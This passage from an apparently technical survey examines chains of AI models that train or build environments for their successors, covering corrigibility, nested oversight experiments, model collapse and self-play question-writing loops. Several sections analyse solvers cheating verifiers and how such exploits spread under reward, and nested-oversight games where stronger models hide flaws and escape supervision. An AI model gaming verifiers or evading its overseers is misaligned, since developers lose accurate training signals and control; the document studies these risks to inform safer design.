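Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that one copy behaves badly. Among three copies, two or more are bad with a probability of about $3\varepsilon^2$, or 0.03 percent when $\varepsilon$ is 1 percent. Exactly one is bad with a probability of about $3\varepsilon$, so this case matters most. If the two sound copies cannot recognise good proposals, the choice is random, the bad proposal wins a third of the time, and the overall failure rate is still $\varepsilon$. If they can cut the bad proposal's chance of winning to one in ten, the failure rate falls to about $0.3\varepsilon$.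 When another step in the cycle triples errors, the error rate is then multiplied by about 0.9 per cycle, which is just enough to stop errors growing without limit.

Christiano pointed out that voting is harder among agents than among computers repeating a calculation, because a decision may have many acceptable answers rather than one right one. If each copy of an agent picks at random among 99 good actions and 1 bad one, and the copies that pick good actions cannot agree with each other, voting may never bring the failure rate below 1 percent. Plans that take many steps add another problem, because the winning proposal may depend on a plan that only one copy understands. A bad copy that is much more capable than the others may also find ways to sway them.

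In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) examined the underlying idea with current models. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, fixed 67.0 percent of the bugs in a software benchmark with a single attempt at each. With eight attempts at each bug, at least one was correct for 79.0 percent of them. When models chose among the attempts by criticising them and comparing them in pairs, the success rate was 76.4 percent.

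Sunkaraneni and colleagues use the same kind of bound as Lu's theorem on repeated checks. If each comparison favours the good candidate with probability $\tfrac12 + \sigma$, a majority of $r$ independent comparisons errs with probability at most $e^{-2r\sigma^2}$. A slight preference is therefore enough, but it can take many comparisons. The bound requires about 285 to push the error below 1 percent when $\sigma = 0.09$, and about 1,440 when $\sigma = 0.04$. In one experiment, giving the selector more information about the software helped far more than extra votes would have. It raised the measured $\sigma$ from 0.04 to 0.09, and the share of the available gain that the selector recovered rose from 24 to 40 percent.

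Selection still fails if the model never proposes a good candidate, and it makes the result worse if the comparator consistently prefers bad ones. Sunkaraneni and colleagues studied selection among answers without training a successor, so their work is evidence about the vote but does not test the loop.

### The basin of attraction

Voting relies on a group to filter out accidental errors. Christiano has also argued that a model with the right kind of motivation will reduce its own errors. His essay *Corrigibility* (2017) calls an AI system corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct its mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and remain in control.

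An ordinary agent with slightly wrong goals would build successors with the same wrong goals, and the distortion would persist or get worse. A corrigible agent would prefer successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it slightly misunderstands those preferences, it can work out that the overseer would want it to understand them better, so small errors would shrink from one generation to the next. Christiano compares the usual view of AI development to walking along a balance beam, where any slip leads to a fall, and his own view to walking along the bottom of a ravine. He calls the range of starting points that lead to a good outcome a broad basin of attraction.

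This claim is about motives, so it does not ensure that the successor is trained well. If it holds, though, a corrigible builder is more likely to report its doubts and accept a repair, which raises the catch rate. Christiano admits that his argument is not formal and that corrigibility learned in training can fail on unusual inputs.

Critics mostly doubt that training can put a model in the basin at all. Developers can observe a model's actions but cannot reliably measure the motives behind them. One critic imagines an AI that decides to help its supervisor except when the supervisor tries to hurt somebody the AI cares about. The exception seems harmless because the situation may never arise, but the AI is no longer corrigible, and tests that never create the situation would not reveal the change. Another writer compares corrigibility to a space probe that accepts new software by radio.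 Engineers can fix almost anything on the probe as long as its receiver works, but one faulty update to the receiver ends all further repairs. In training environments, the equivalent of the receiver is whatever lets people inspect and change the verifiers.

### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the main case against the method in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies.

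Yudkowsky's central objection is that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning. Good people could operate a computer's elements by hand without anyone understanding the program it runs, and their goodness would have no effect on what the program does. He expected something similar when many copies of a limited agent, each working for a day, solve a problem none of them understands. Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. He answered that harmful behaviour comes from specific optimization pressures, so the aim is to start with weak agents that lack such pressures and combine them without adding any. He thought experiments should settle whether small pieces of work can add up to deep understanding.

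A later commenter replied that of course such pressures exist, as they do whenever one person works on another's behalf. Christiano said that removing them was a goal and listed ways they could return. One way was selection among patterns that spread from copy to copy, which closely resembles the spread of an exploit because it earns reward.

Yudkowsky also objected to the lack of an outside score. He described a Go-playing network whose moves improve somewhat when it runs for longer. A developer trains a new network to reproduce the state that the old one reaches after 100 passes, then repeats the process with the new network. If the original network's judgement stops improving at some point, the chain stops improving there too, because the training uses no information about who is winning. Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as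 they like, but he thought this was good enough because people would eventually reach adequate answers.

The third objection concerns imitation. Yudkowsky thought that a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, but that producing one would require an extremely capable AI. Developers can check that an imperfect imitation does what they asked, but checking that it does nothing else is much harder. His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube correctly and also uses the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He proposed having a smarter overseer with access to the weaker model's internal workings look for side effects, and using other methods to find the situations in which a model would behave worst. He called both problems hard and said that a proof that either was unsolvable would largely convince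 him that his approach was doomed.

Neither side had evidence from a real chain, but participants did identify what evidence would matter, including evidence on whether imperfect copies lose competence or trustworthiness first.

### Chains of models that researchers have run

Some later experiments train a sequence of models, each on labels from the one before, and compare the result with training the last model directly on the first model's labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained large models on answers from smaller, less accurate ones. They measured the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy the student would reach if trained on correct answers, and how much of that gap the student recovered. If the supervisor scores 60 percent and the student scores 70 percent but would have scored 80 percent with correct answers, the student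 has recovered half the gap.

Students almost always did better than their supervisors. They also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, since their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. These results are a reason to expect each generation to correct some of the previous one's errors, at least when those errors are hard to imitate.

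Burns and colleagues then tried what they call bootstrapping, passing the labels through two intermediate sizes of model before training the largest one. On chess puzzles this clearly beat training the largest model directly on the original labels. It helped only a little on language tasks in preliminary experiments, and it did not help at all in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

For mathematics, *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports the opposite of the chess result. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher's probabilities serve as the training signal. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train only the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, then distilled its skill up a chain of larger models, in some cases through every size to 14 billion. Every chain scored slightly below direct distillation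 from the smallest model (76.8 against 77.7 percent at the largest size), and longer chains did slightly worse than shorter ones.

In that study, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the chain scored 53.0 percent, well above the 39.8 percent of the small expert that had taught it, yet the next model learned less from it than from the small expert directly. A higher test score therefore does not guarantee a better teacher, and a developer who selects builders by their scores might not notice that the next model learns less. The study's ethics statement warns that chains may amplify a teacher's biases and unsafe habits even while accuracy improves, but the experiments did not measure this.

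In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) found that a chain of models, each training the next, can improve when the labels are filtered. Using problems with known answers, they trained a small network to predict from a teacher's internal activity whether the teacher's answer is correct. The student trained only on the answers the network rated most likely to be correct. In the chess experiments, 95 percent of the answers that passed the filter were correct. When each student became the next teacher, the gains grew along the chain. As the students got larger, the chain also outperformed training a student directly from the first teacher.

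The filter also helped in mathematics, where the students learned by reinforcement learning. One teacher solved about 4 percent of the test problems. Its student's score rose from 10.9 to 22.0 percent with filtered answers, compared with 19.6 percent with unfiltered ones and 22.9 percent with correct ones. The filter depends on answers from outside the chain. It worked on new problems of the same type but got worse when the type of task changed, so a filter trained on one kind of environment may not transfer to another.

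### Oversight in many small steps

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, calculated whether a chain of overseers can keep control of a much stronger model. In this scheme, which they call nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

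They express strength as Elo ratings, the system used in chess. An overseer with rating $E_G$ beats an opponent with rating $E_H$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

Suppose the model to be controlled is 1,000 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, and the task gives overseers a 700-point advantage over equally capable opponents. In a single step, the overseer is at a 300-point disadvantage and succeeds 15 percent of the time. With two steps of 500 points each, the overseer has a 200-point advantage at each step, and overall success rises to 58 percent. Six steps give 76 percent. Beyond that, the added chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps, and twenty steps give 63 percent.

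Clark's calculation assumes a fixed failure rate per generation, so each added generation increases the total risk. Here, smaller steps carry less risk each, so a longer chain can be safer, up to a point. This requires overseers to have an advantage over equally capable opponents. Without that advantage, a single step is best and the outlook is poor.

Engels and colleagues estimated the ratings from four games between language models. With a 400-point gap, the best chain succeeded 9.4 percent of the time in a simulated attempt to escape supervision, 10.0 percent in a game about finding flaws hidden in code, and 13.5 percent in a social deduction game. It succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in a debate game, where a judge who guesses is right half the time. The code game is the most similar to inspecting environments. In that game, being stronger helped models more with hiding flaws than with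 finding them, mainly because stronger models' altered programs more often worked as intended.

The researchers tested only single steps and calculated the results for whole chains from them. They treated the steps as independent, although errors at one step could make the next easier or harder. They also instructed the models to act as adversaries, and a builder that makes honest mistakes may be easier to oversee.

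### What carries over to environments

A builder that writes tasks and verifiers is like the combined system in iterated amplification, since both supply the signal that trains the successor. But an environment is easier to check than most subanswers because it runs as code. A reviewer can run the verifier on correct work, sabotaged work and no work at all, much as the program in the 2018 experiments looked up facts. In the invented spreadsheet task, changing one sales figure and recalculating exposed the typed-in total without anyone having to trust the builder. Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube problem still applies, because running the reference solution shows that correct work passes, but showing that only correct work passes requires a search for every way to cheat.

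The solver carries out such a search during training, so mistakes have more severe consequences than they do in imitation. If 1 percent of a model's training answers are wrong, a student that imitates them learns from those wrong answers, and the weak-to-strong experiments suggest that it may not even copy them all. Now suppose 1 percent of environments contain an exploit that the solver finds in one attempt out of a hundred. Each time the exploit earns reward, training makes the solver more likely to use it again, until most attempts at those environments may use it, and the behaviour can spread to environments where the solver had not yet tried it. Christiano and colleagues expected that many real applications of amplification would also train the model to maximise a learned reward, which would expose them to the same pressure.

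The solver's search also leaves evidence of defects. An attempt that earns full reward with the formulas still broken stays in the logs, where a reviewer or the next builder can find it, whereas a wrong subanswer inside a tree is combined into the final answer and is no longer visible.

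## Model collapse from training on synthetic data

Model collapse is the deterioration that can occur when each generation of a model trains on text or images produced by an earlier one. Rare material disappears first, then overall quality declines. Researchers have repeated this process for ten or more generations. Training models in environments built by earlier models creates a similar loop, but learning from reward differs from copying a predecessor's output. Model collapse is therefore a much better analogy for a skewed task mix than for exploits.

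### The 2024 experiment

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration of model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They took OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia text. They then cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens (word fragments) and had the model continue each block with 64 more. The continuations formed a dataset as large as the original, and they trained the next model on it instead of the Wikipedia text.

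Each model's score was its perplexity on the original text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. The model scored 115 before the extra training and 34 after training on real text. Later generations, trained only on generated text, scored 20 to 28 points worse. The decline was minor when every generation also received a random 10 percent of the original text.

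Later models produced more of the text that the first model rated as very likely, but also some text that the first model would never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. A penalty on repeated phrases made the models worse, roughly doubling their perplexity.

Shumailov and colleagues attribute model collapse to three sources of error: finite samples, models too simple to represent the data, and imperfect training. Finite samples alone can cause it. If a kind of sentence has a probability below 1 in $M$, a dataset of $M$ sentences contains fewer than one on average. Once a generation's dataset contains none, the next model cannot learn that kind of sentence, and it never returns. In the idealised case, an outcome with starting probability $q$ eventually disappears with probability $1-q$, and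 the models end up producing only one outcome.

The models in this experiment probably collapsed faster partly because of how they generated text. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so tends to leave out unusual ones. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that errors in their own chains of models rose faster when the models favoured their most likely words.

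### A bell curve refitted a hundred times

A bell curve shows the effect of finite samples without any neural network. Start with a curve of variance $\sigma^2$, draw $n$ samples, fit a new curve to them, draw $n$ samples from that one, and so on. Maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting, estimates the variance as the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is a little too small on average:

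$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2] = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2.$$

With 100 samples per generation, the expected variance shrinks by 1 percent each generation, so after 100 generations about 37 percent of the original remains ($0.99^{100}$). With 10,000 samples per generation, about 99 percent would remain.

The typical chain ends with less variance than the average, because the random errors multiply from one generation to the next and a few chains that happen to widen pull the average up. Half of all chains end with less than about 13 percent of the original variance.

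Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the bias from the variance estimate, so the expected variance stays constant across generations. The variance in a typical chain still falls to about 36 percent of its starting value after 100 generations. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance in this unbiased version goes to zero with probability 1.

The centre of the curve also drifts. In the unbiased version, each refit adds $\sigma^2/n$ to the expected squared distance from the original centre. After 100 generations of 100 samples, this comes to $\sigma^2$, a shift of one original standard deviation. A chain can narrow and drift at the same time, so measuring only variety would miss the drift.

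### Keeping the old data

In these chains, each synthetic dataset replaces the one before. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacement with accumulation, in which every generation trains on the original data plus everything earlier models generated. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose with each generation under replacement but stayed level or fell under accumulation.

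The difference is easy to explain for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each generation of synthetic data carries fresh noise. Under replacement, every generation's noise adds its full amount to the squared error. Under accumulation, the data from generation $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the total when they arrive, so their noise shifts the fit by $1/i$ as much and adds $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error. The sum of $1/i^2$ never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64.

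The table gives test error as a multiple of the first model's. In the middle column, each generation discards the old data but trains on a synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one would have been.

| Generations | Replace | Replace, with growing datasets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

A larger synthetic dataset slows the growth of errors, but keeping the original data makes the error level off, at 64 percent above where it started. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the same point about accumulating real and synthetic data in general, that the final model does worse than one trained on real data alone.

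Accumulation also worked less well for face images than for stories. The error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces kept the main kinds of variation, such as gender, but no longer showed glasses and accessories.

### What counts as collapse

Researchers can disagree about whether the same result shows model collapse. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same figure as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe this case and count eight definitions of collapse across 28 papers. Some define it as any rise in error, some as error that grows without limit, and some as the disappearance of rare data.

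Schaeffer and colleagues argue that catastrophic forms of model collapse are unlikely for models trained on web text, because old text stays online while new synthetic text accumulates. They expect some rare data to disappear, but say it is unclear how much or how fast. Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation paper, so the two papers are not independent.

Their argument about speed is the most relevant here. In a simple model where outcomes disappear through chance in sampling, the expected number of generations until only one outcome remains is proportional to the size of the dataset times its entropy, a measure of variety. Public text runs to about a quadrillion tokens, so by this estimate developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, call collapse inevitable for models that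 train only on synthetic data. Both claims can be true, since collapse can be inevitable but too slow for developers ever to see it.

Other kinds of deterioration appear sooner. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained chains of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. When a chain started from 32,768 photographs, the early models produced new images, but after several generations the models could only copy their training images. The number of training images stayed the same, but their entropy fell because they gathered into tight clusters. Entropy predicted the copying much better than variance did. When a chain started from only 1,024 images, the first model already copied its training images.

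### Fresh data and models that feed one another

Recent theory gives a more exact account of what a supply of real data does. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, study chains in which a share $\alpha$ of each training set is fresh real data and the rest comes from the current model. Mixing moves the training data closer to the real distribution, shrinking any gap by a factor of $1-\alpha$. Their measure of divergence is a squared gap, so it shrinks by $(1-\alpha)^2$. Training then adds a new error $\varepsilon_k^2$ in generation $k$. After $N$ generations, up to constant factors and a bias term, the divergence is

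$$D_N \approx \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} (1-\alpha)^{2(N-1-k)}\,\varepsilon_k^2.$$

With 10 percent fresh data, an error made five generations ago retains 35 percent of its original size, compared with 0.1 percent when half the data is fresh. If every generation added the same error, the total would level off at 5.3 times that error with 10 percent fresh data and at 1.3 times with 50 percent. This accumulation follows the earlier recurrence for defects, with a carry-over factor of $(1-\alpha)^2$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of fresh data.

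The theorem requires the errors to be small and their total to be finite. Khelifa and colleagues prove that the divergence cannot vanish if each generation adds an error above some minimum. Their test on artificial data over 20 generations fits the formula. The distribution spread out steadily with 10 percent fresh data, degraded moderately with 50 percent, and stayed stable with 90 percent.

When several models train on each other's output, fresh data does not always prevent collapse. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) draw each model as a point and each transfer of data as an arrow. They call a source stable if it never updates, such as real data or a frozen model. They define a model as collapsed if its error grows without limit relative to the error of a model trained on the same amount of real data. For linear regression and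 a wider class of estimators, they prove that a model collapses if data reaches it from any model that has no path back to a stable source.

In one example, three models train only on each other, so their errors grow without limit. A fourth model trains mostly on real data and gets the rest from one of the three, and it collapses too. If the unstable model supplies 10 percent of the data, the fourth model's fit moves 10 percent of the way towards that model's answer and includes 1 percent of its squared error, which still grows without limit. This suggests that if a developer buys some of its environments from a supplier whose models learn only from one another, having sound environments of its own does not cancel the supplier's errors.

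### Filtering synthetic data through a verifier

Developers usually filter synthetic data before training on it, using a program, a judging model or a person. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), small models learned arithmetic from examples that a generator model produced and the researchers selected with varying accuracy. Without verification, even 10 million examples, 50 times the generator's original training set, produced a worse model than the generator. On a scale where 0.5 means random selection and 1 means perfect selection, the new model overtook the generator at about 0.6, so even a mediocre verifier was enough for improvement over one generation.

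*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens over many rounds when the verifier is mistaken. It again uses a linear model, $y = x^\top\theta^\star + \text{noise}$, where $\theta^\star$ is the list of true coefficients. The first model is fitted to a small amount of real data. It then generates new data points, the verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the next model trains only on the accepted points.

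The verifier has its own idea of the coefficients, $\theta_c$, which Yi and colleagues call its knowledge centre. It accepts a point if

$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c,$$

where $r$ sets how strict it is and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. The distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^\star$ is its bias. Over a single round, filtering removes erratic points and so reduces random error, but it also pulls the fit towards $\theta_c$. The new model is better if the verifier's bias is small and enough points pass.

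For many rounds, let $E_k$ be the expected squared distance between the model's coefficients after round $k$ and the verifier's. Their theorem then amounts to the bound

$$E_k \le \rho^{2k}E_0 + \frac{p\sigma^2}{\rho}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\rho^{2i}}{n_{k-i}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is a constant between 0 and 1, $p$ is the number of coefficients, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $n_j$ is the number of accepted points per coefficient in round $j$. The first term is the starting distance, which shrinks with every round. The second is the sampling noise of each round, with older rounds counting less. The true value $\theta^\star$ does not appear in the bound, and if $n_j$ grows without limit, both terms vanish and the model ends up at $\theta_c$.

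### When the verifier is biased

Suppose there is one coefficient, its true value is 0, and the verifier's centre is 1. The first model's estimate is −2, and each round closes a fifth of the remaining distance to the centre. The estimate is −0.5 after three rounds, 0.02 after five, 0.7 after ten and 0.97 after twenty. The model improves for the first five rounds, and a developer watching its test scores would think the training was working. After that, the estimate moves away from the true value towards the verifier's incorrect centre. It ends closer to the true value than it began, but if the first estimate had been −0.5, it would have ended further away.

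A stricter verifier makes the chain reach the same endpoint faster, as Yi and colleagues confirmed in simulations of 60 rounds. Stricter verification therefore also speeds up convergence on whatever the verifier gets wrong.

Experiments on image and text models also tested the theory. An image model started from 500 handwritten digits, and in each of 40 rounds it trained on the tenth of its own output that a second network rated most realistic. It reached 21.17 on a standard measure of image error, against 17.56 for a model trained on all 60,000 real digits. Without filtering, the images degraded badly. The rating network had trained on those 60,000 real digits, so the gain came indirectly from real data. With rating networks trained on fewer real digits, the model stopped improving early and in some cases got worse.

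The researchers kept the best tenth of each digit separately so that digits that are easy to draw would not crowd out the rest. Even so, they think the rating network rejected unusual images too often. A text model that summarised news for 15 rounds also improved and then levelled off. Its verifier compared each summary with a human-written one, an unusually strong check.

*Spend Wisely* (2025) found a similar pattern in mathematical reasoning, where a reward model selected the training data. With a constant amount of data per round, performance rose and then fell. Increasing the amount each round usually kept performance rising.

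The theorem assumes a fixed verifier outside the training loop. If the verifier is a copy of the current model, it is centred on the model's own estimate, so it rejects outliers evenly on both sides and leaves the average unchanged. Filtering makes each random step smaller but does not steer successive estimates towards the truth. A reviewer from the same model line as the builder is closer to this case than to the theorem's.

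### Rare data and rare kinds of task

Rare kinds of task in a curriculum are analogous to rare data. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 environments involve reconciling two conflicting spreadsheets, and that each generation's builder writes 1,000 new environments by sampling from the mix it learned. The chance that this kind of task has disappeared is 21 percent after five generations, 42 percent after ten and about half after thirteen.

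This can happen even if nobody prefers some tasks over others, though a preference for tasks that are easy to check would speed it up. The argument that collapse would be slow does not apply here, because it assumed a quadrillion tokens of text, and a curriculum may have only thousands or tens of thousands of environments. Variety can also fall while the number of tasks stays the same, as it did for the image models, if a builder mostly rewrites old tasks with new names and numbers.

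A developer can prevent this loss of variety more easily in training environments than in text, by listing the kinds of tasks it wants and giving the builder a quota for each, as Yi and colleagues did for digits. Quotas protect only the kinds on the list, though. Experiments in which a model writes its own tasks for several rounds could test whether builders actually lose variety.

### Archives and outside anchors

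Accumulating data corresponds to keeping an archive of old environments. The archive shows which kinds of task once existed, so a builder can notice that one has gone missing. Old environments are less useful for training than old text. A stronger solver passes every attempt at an old task and so learns nothing from it. The first curriculum may also contain exploits, which the archive preserves, whereas the first dataset in the language experiments is correct by definition because the models are supposed to reproduce it.

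Fresh data corresponds to an outside anchor, such as tasks that people write. The parallel is close for the task mix, because the gap in the diffusion models shrinks by the same factor of $1-\alpha$ as in the earlier calculation. Fresh tasks are less effective against exploits, because people can also write verifiers that accept cheating.

The checks that decide which environments enter training are the closest match to a biased verifier. If those checks favour tidy tasks with a single right answer, the theorem suggests that the curriculum will move towards them whatever mix it started with.

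### Exploits spread where rare data vanishes

A rare behaviour most likely disappears under model collapse, but under reward it spreads if it scores better than the alternatives. Suppose a solver cheats in 1 percent of its attempts and the cheat always passes, while honest attempts pass half the time. The developer keeps the attempts that pass and trains the next model to imitate them. The ratio of cheating to honest attempts then doubles every round, so cheating makes up 2 percent of attempts after one round, 56 percent after seven and 91 percent after ten.

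This calculation uses the same generate, verify and retrain cycle that saved the image models from collapse. Yi and colleagues distinguish their method from reinforcement learning, which maximizes reward instead of trying to recover a true distribution. Reinforcement learning would probably find and reinforce the exploit faster, because the solver also explores new behaviour while it trains. The theory of collapse is therefore of little use for predicting how quickly an exploit spreads, and the accumulation result does not carry over. In linear regression, each generation's noise has less effect as data accumulates. An exploit in 10 of 10,000 environments is also diluted, but the solver may still learn it and use it in other environments.

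### Environments that can be run

A reviewer cannot tell from one sentence of synthetic text whether it is typical of human writing, but can test an environment by running it. A check such as the recalculation in the spreadsheet example has essentially no bias in judging the property it tests, and Yi and colleagues predict steady improvement in that case. Somebody still has to choose which properties to test.

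### A builder that improves

Most experiments on collapse pass data between models of equal size, and without a verifier such a chain has no source of new ability. A model that builds environments for its successor may be more capable than its own predecessor, because it was trained as a solver with feedback from running code. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* also predicts that generations of learners can settle on a well-structured dataset instead of degrading, although this result is for very simple networks.

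Exploits also spread more slowly when the solver is more capable, because it has less to gain from cheating. In the calculation above, if honest attempts passed 95 percent of the time instead of half the time, the ratio of cheating to honest attempts would grow by about 5 percent per round, and cheating would still be under 2 percent of attempts after ten rounds. But developers want tasks that the solver often fails, and each time they raise the difficulty, they make cheating more advantageous again.

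## Experiments in which a model writes its own tasks for several rounds

Since 2025, researchers have run a small version of the loop. One copy of a language model writes questions, another copy learns by answering them, and the two take turns training for several rounds. These experiments resemble model-built environments more closely than chains of copied text do, because the model learns from reward. Researchers can also track how many answer keys are correct and how varied the questions are from round to round.

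### How a challenger and a solver train each other

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that several later systems follow. It starts with two copies of one pretrained model, such as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base. One copy, the challenger, is the builder and is told only to write a new and difficult mathematics problem. The other copy is the solver.

In each round, the challenger trains for five steps while the solver stays fixed. The challenger then writes 8,000 questions. The solver answers each one ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, which is treated as correct. The researchers keep a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the label. The solver then trains for 15 steps on the remaining questions, earning a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 otherwise.

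An environment here is just a question with a label. A wrong label is worse than an ordinary broken task because the model earns full reward for one particular wrong answer and nothing for a correct one.

### Why the reward favours questions that split the solver

The challenger's reward for a question is

$$r = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right| - \frac{|C|}{B}\right).$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of the solver's ten answers that match the label, $B$ is the number of questions in the batch, and $|C|$ is the number of questions in the batch with similar wording, including this one. Ignoring the last term, a question earns 1 if five answers match the label, 0.6 if seven or three match, and 0 if all ten match. The solver learns most from an even split because training compares its attempts.

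However, $\hat p$ measures agreement among the solver's answers, not their correctness. Suppose the solver answers one question correctly half the time and otherwise gives wrong answers that rarely match. In a vote among ten answers, the correct one wins about 99 percent of the time. On a second question, the solver is also correct half the time, but otherwise it always forgets the same case and gives the same wrong answer, so the vote picks that wrong answer about half the time. Both questions earn the challenger the same average reward, about 0.75, and pass the filter equally often, so the formula does not steer the challenger away from questions of the second kind.

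### Label accuracy in R-Zero

Three rounds of training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.9 percent, but the labels became less accurate. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each round and treated the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o as correct. By that standard, 79 percent of the labels were correct in the first round, 69 percent in the second and 63 percent in the third.

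The solver improved over the three rounds. On the first round's questions, the untrained model scored 48 percent and the solver after three rounds scored 61 percent. But the questions got harder faster than the solver improved. The solver from the first round scored 59 percent on the first round's questions and 47 percent on the third round's.

A second measurement, which used Google's Gemini as the reference, showed fewer correct labels and a steeper fall. It also covered a variant in which one model both writes and answers the questions.

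| Round | Labels correct, two models | Mathematics score, two models | Labels correct, one model | Mathematics score, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

The two references differ by 8 to 14 points on the same rounds, so the true level is uncertain, but both show a decline.

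The share of wrong labels in the two-model version rose from 29 percent to 44, 51 and then 58 percent. Fitting the earlier recurrence for defects to the first three points gives a carry-over factor of 0.5 and a forecast of 55 percent for the fourth round, slightly below the actual 58. The fit is only weak evidence that wrong labels carry over between rounds, because harder questions produce more wrong labels on their own and this experiment cannot separate the two causes.

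The one-model variant of R-Zero is more relevant to successive generations, because whatever the model learns from answering questions also changes how it writes them. In standard R-Zero, the solver never becomes the challenger, so any bad habits it picks up can influence the questions only through the challenger's reward. The one-model variant had less accurate labels in every round, and its score peaked after the first. Huang and colleagues suspect overconfidence, since a question-setter and a solver with the same biases will tend to agree on the same mistakes. Another possible cause is that training one model towards two different goals works less well.

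Wrong labels probably don't explain the whole decline in scores. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after the first round, when 71 percent of its labels were correct, while a 4-billion-parameter model was still improving in the third round, when 49 percent of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that a form of model collapse also contributes.

### Labels that improve

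Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Easy Samples Are All You Need* that labels improved over the rounds. Their method, EasyRL, has the model label existing problems instead of writing new ones. The researchers took 20,000 problems from a mathematics collection with difficulty ratings, kept the answers to 2,000 easy ones and withheld the answers to 18,000 harder ones. The model first trains on the easy problems, then answers each hard problem twice. If the two answers match, that answer becomes the label. If they differ, the model reviews both and chooses one or solves the problem again. The most uncertain problems wait for the next round.

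For a 7-billion-parameter model, label accuracy on the withheld problems was 41.1 percent in the first round, 46.0 percent in the second and 46.5 percent in the third. This is consistent with R-Zero because the pool of problems is fixed, so a better solver produces more accurate labels. R-Zero's later solvers likewise did better on the first round's questions.

Label accuracy fell to 29.5 percent in the second round and 14.1 percent in the third, when EasyRL selected smaller, harder sets from the remaining problems. The model's average on mathematics benchmarks still rose from 46.6 to 50.6 in the third round, perhaps because the 2,000 problems with true answers stayed in the training data. In a five-round run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 37.1 to 40.3 over three rounds, then levelled off at 40.4 and 39.5. Yu and colleagues think accumulated label noise may have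 caused the plateau.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) adds a judge, a third model that scores answers, so that the loop can include tasks with no single correct answer, such as creative writing. The judge keeps training alongside the challenger and the solver on pairs of answers, labelling one answer in each pair as better based on how the models produced it. In the first kind of pair, the solver's answer should beat the challenger's, because only the solver trains to answer questions. In the second kind, the challenger splits a task into subtasks, the solver completes them, and the challenger combines the results. By the principle of iterated amplification, the combined answer should beat the solver's direct one.

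To test these assumptions, Chu and colleagues asked an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answer in each pair was better. It agreed with the first kind of label 87.9 percent of the time in the first round and about 66 percent later, staying above 60 percent in every round. Its agreement with the second kind started at 21.1 percent, stayed below 50 percent through the third round, and later reached about 70 to 80 percent, which suggests that splitting a task helps only once the solver can do the parts.

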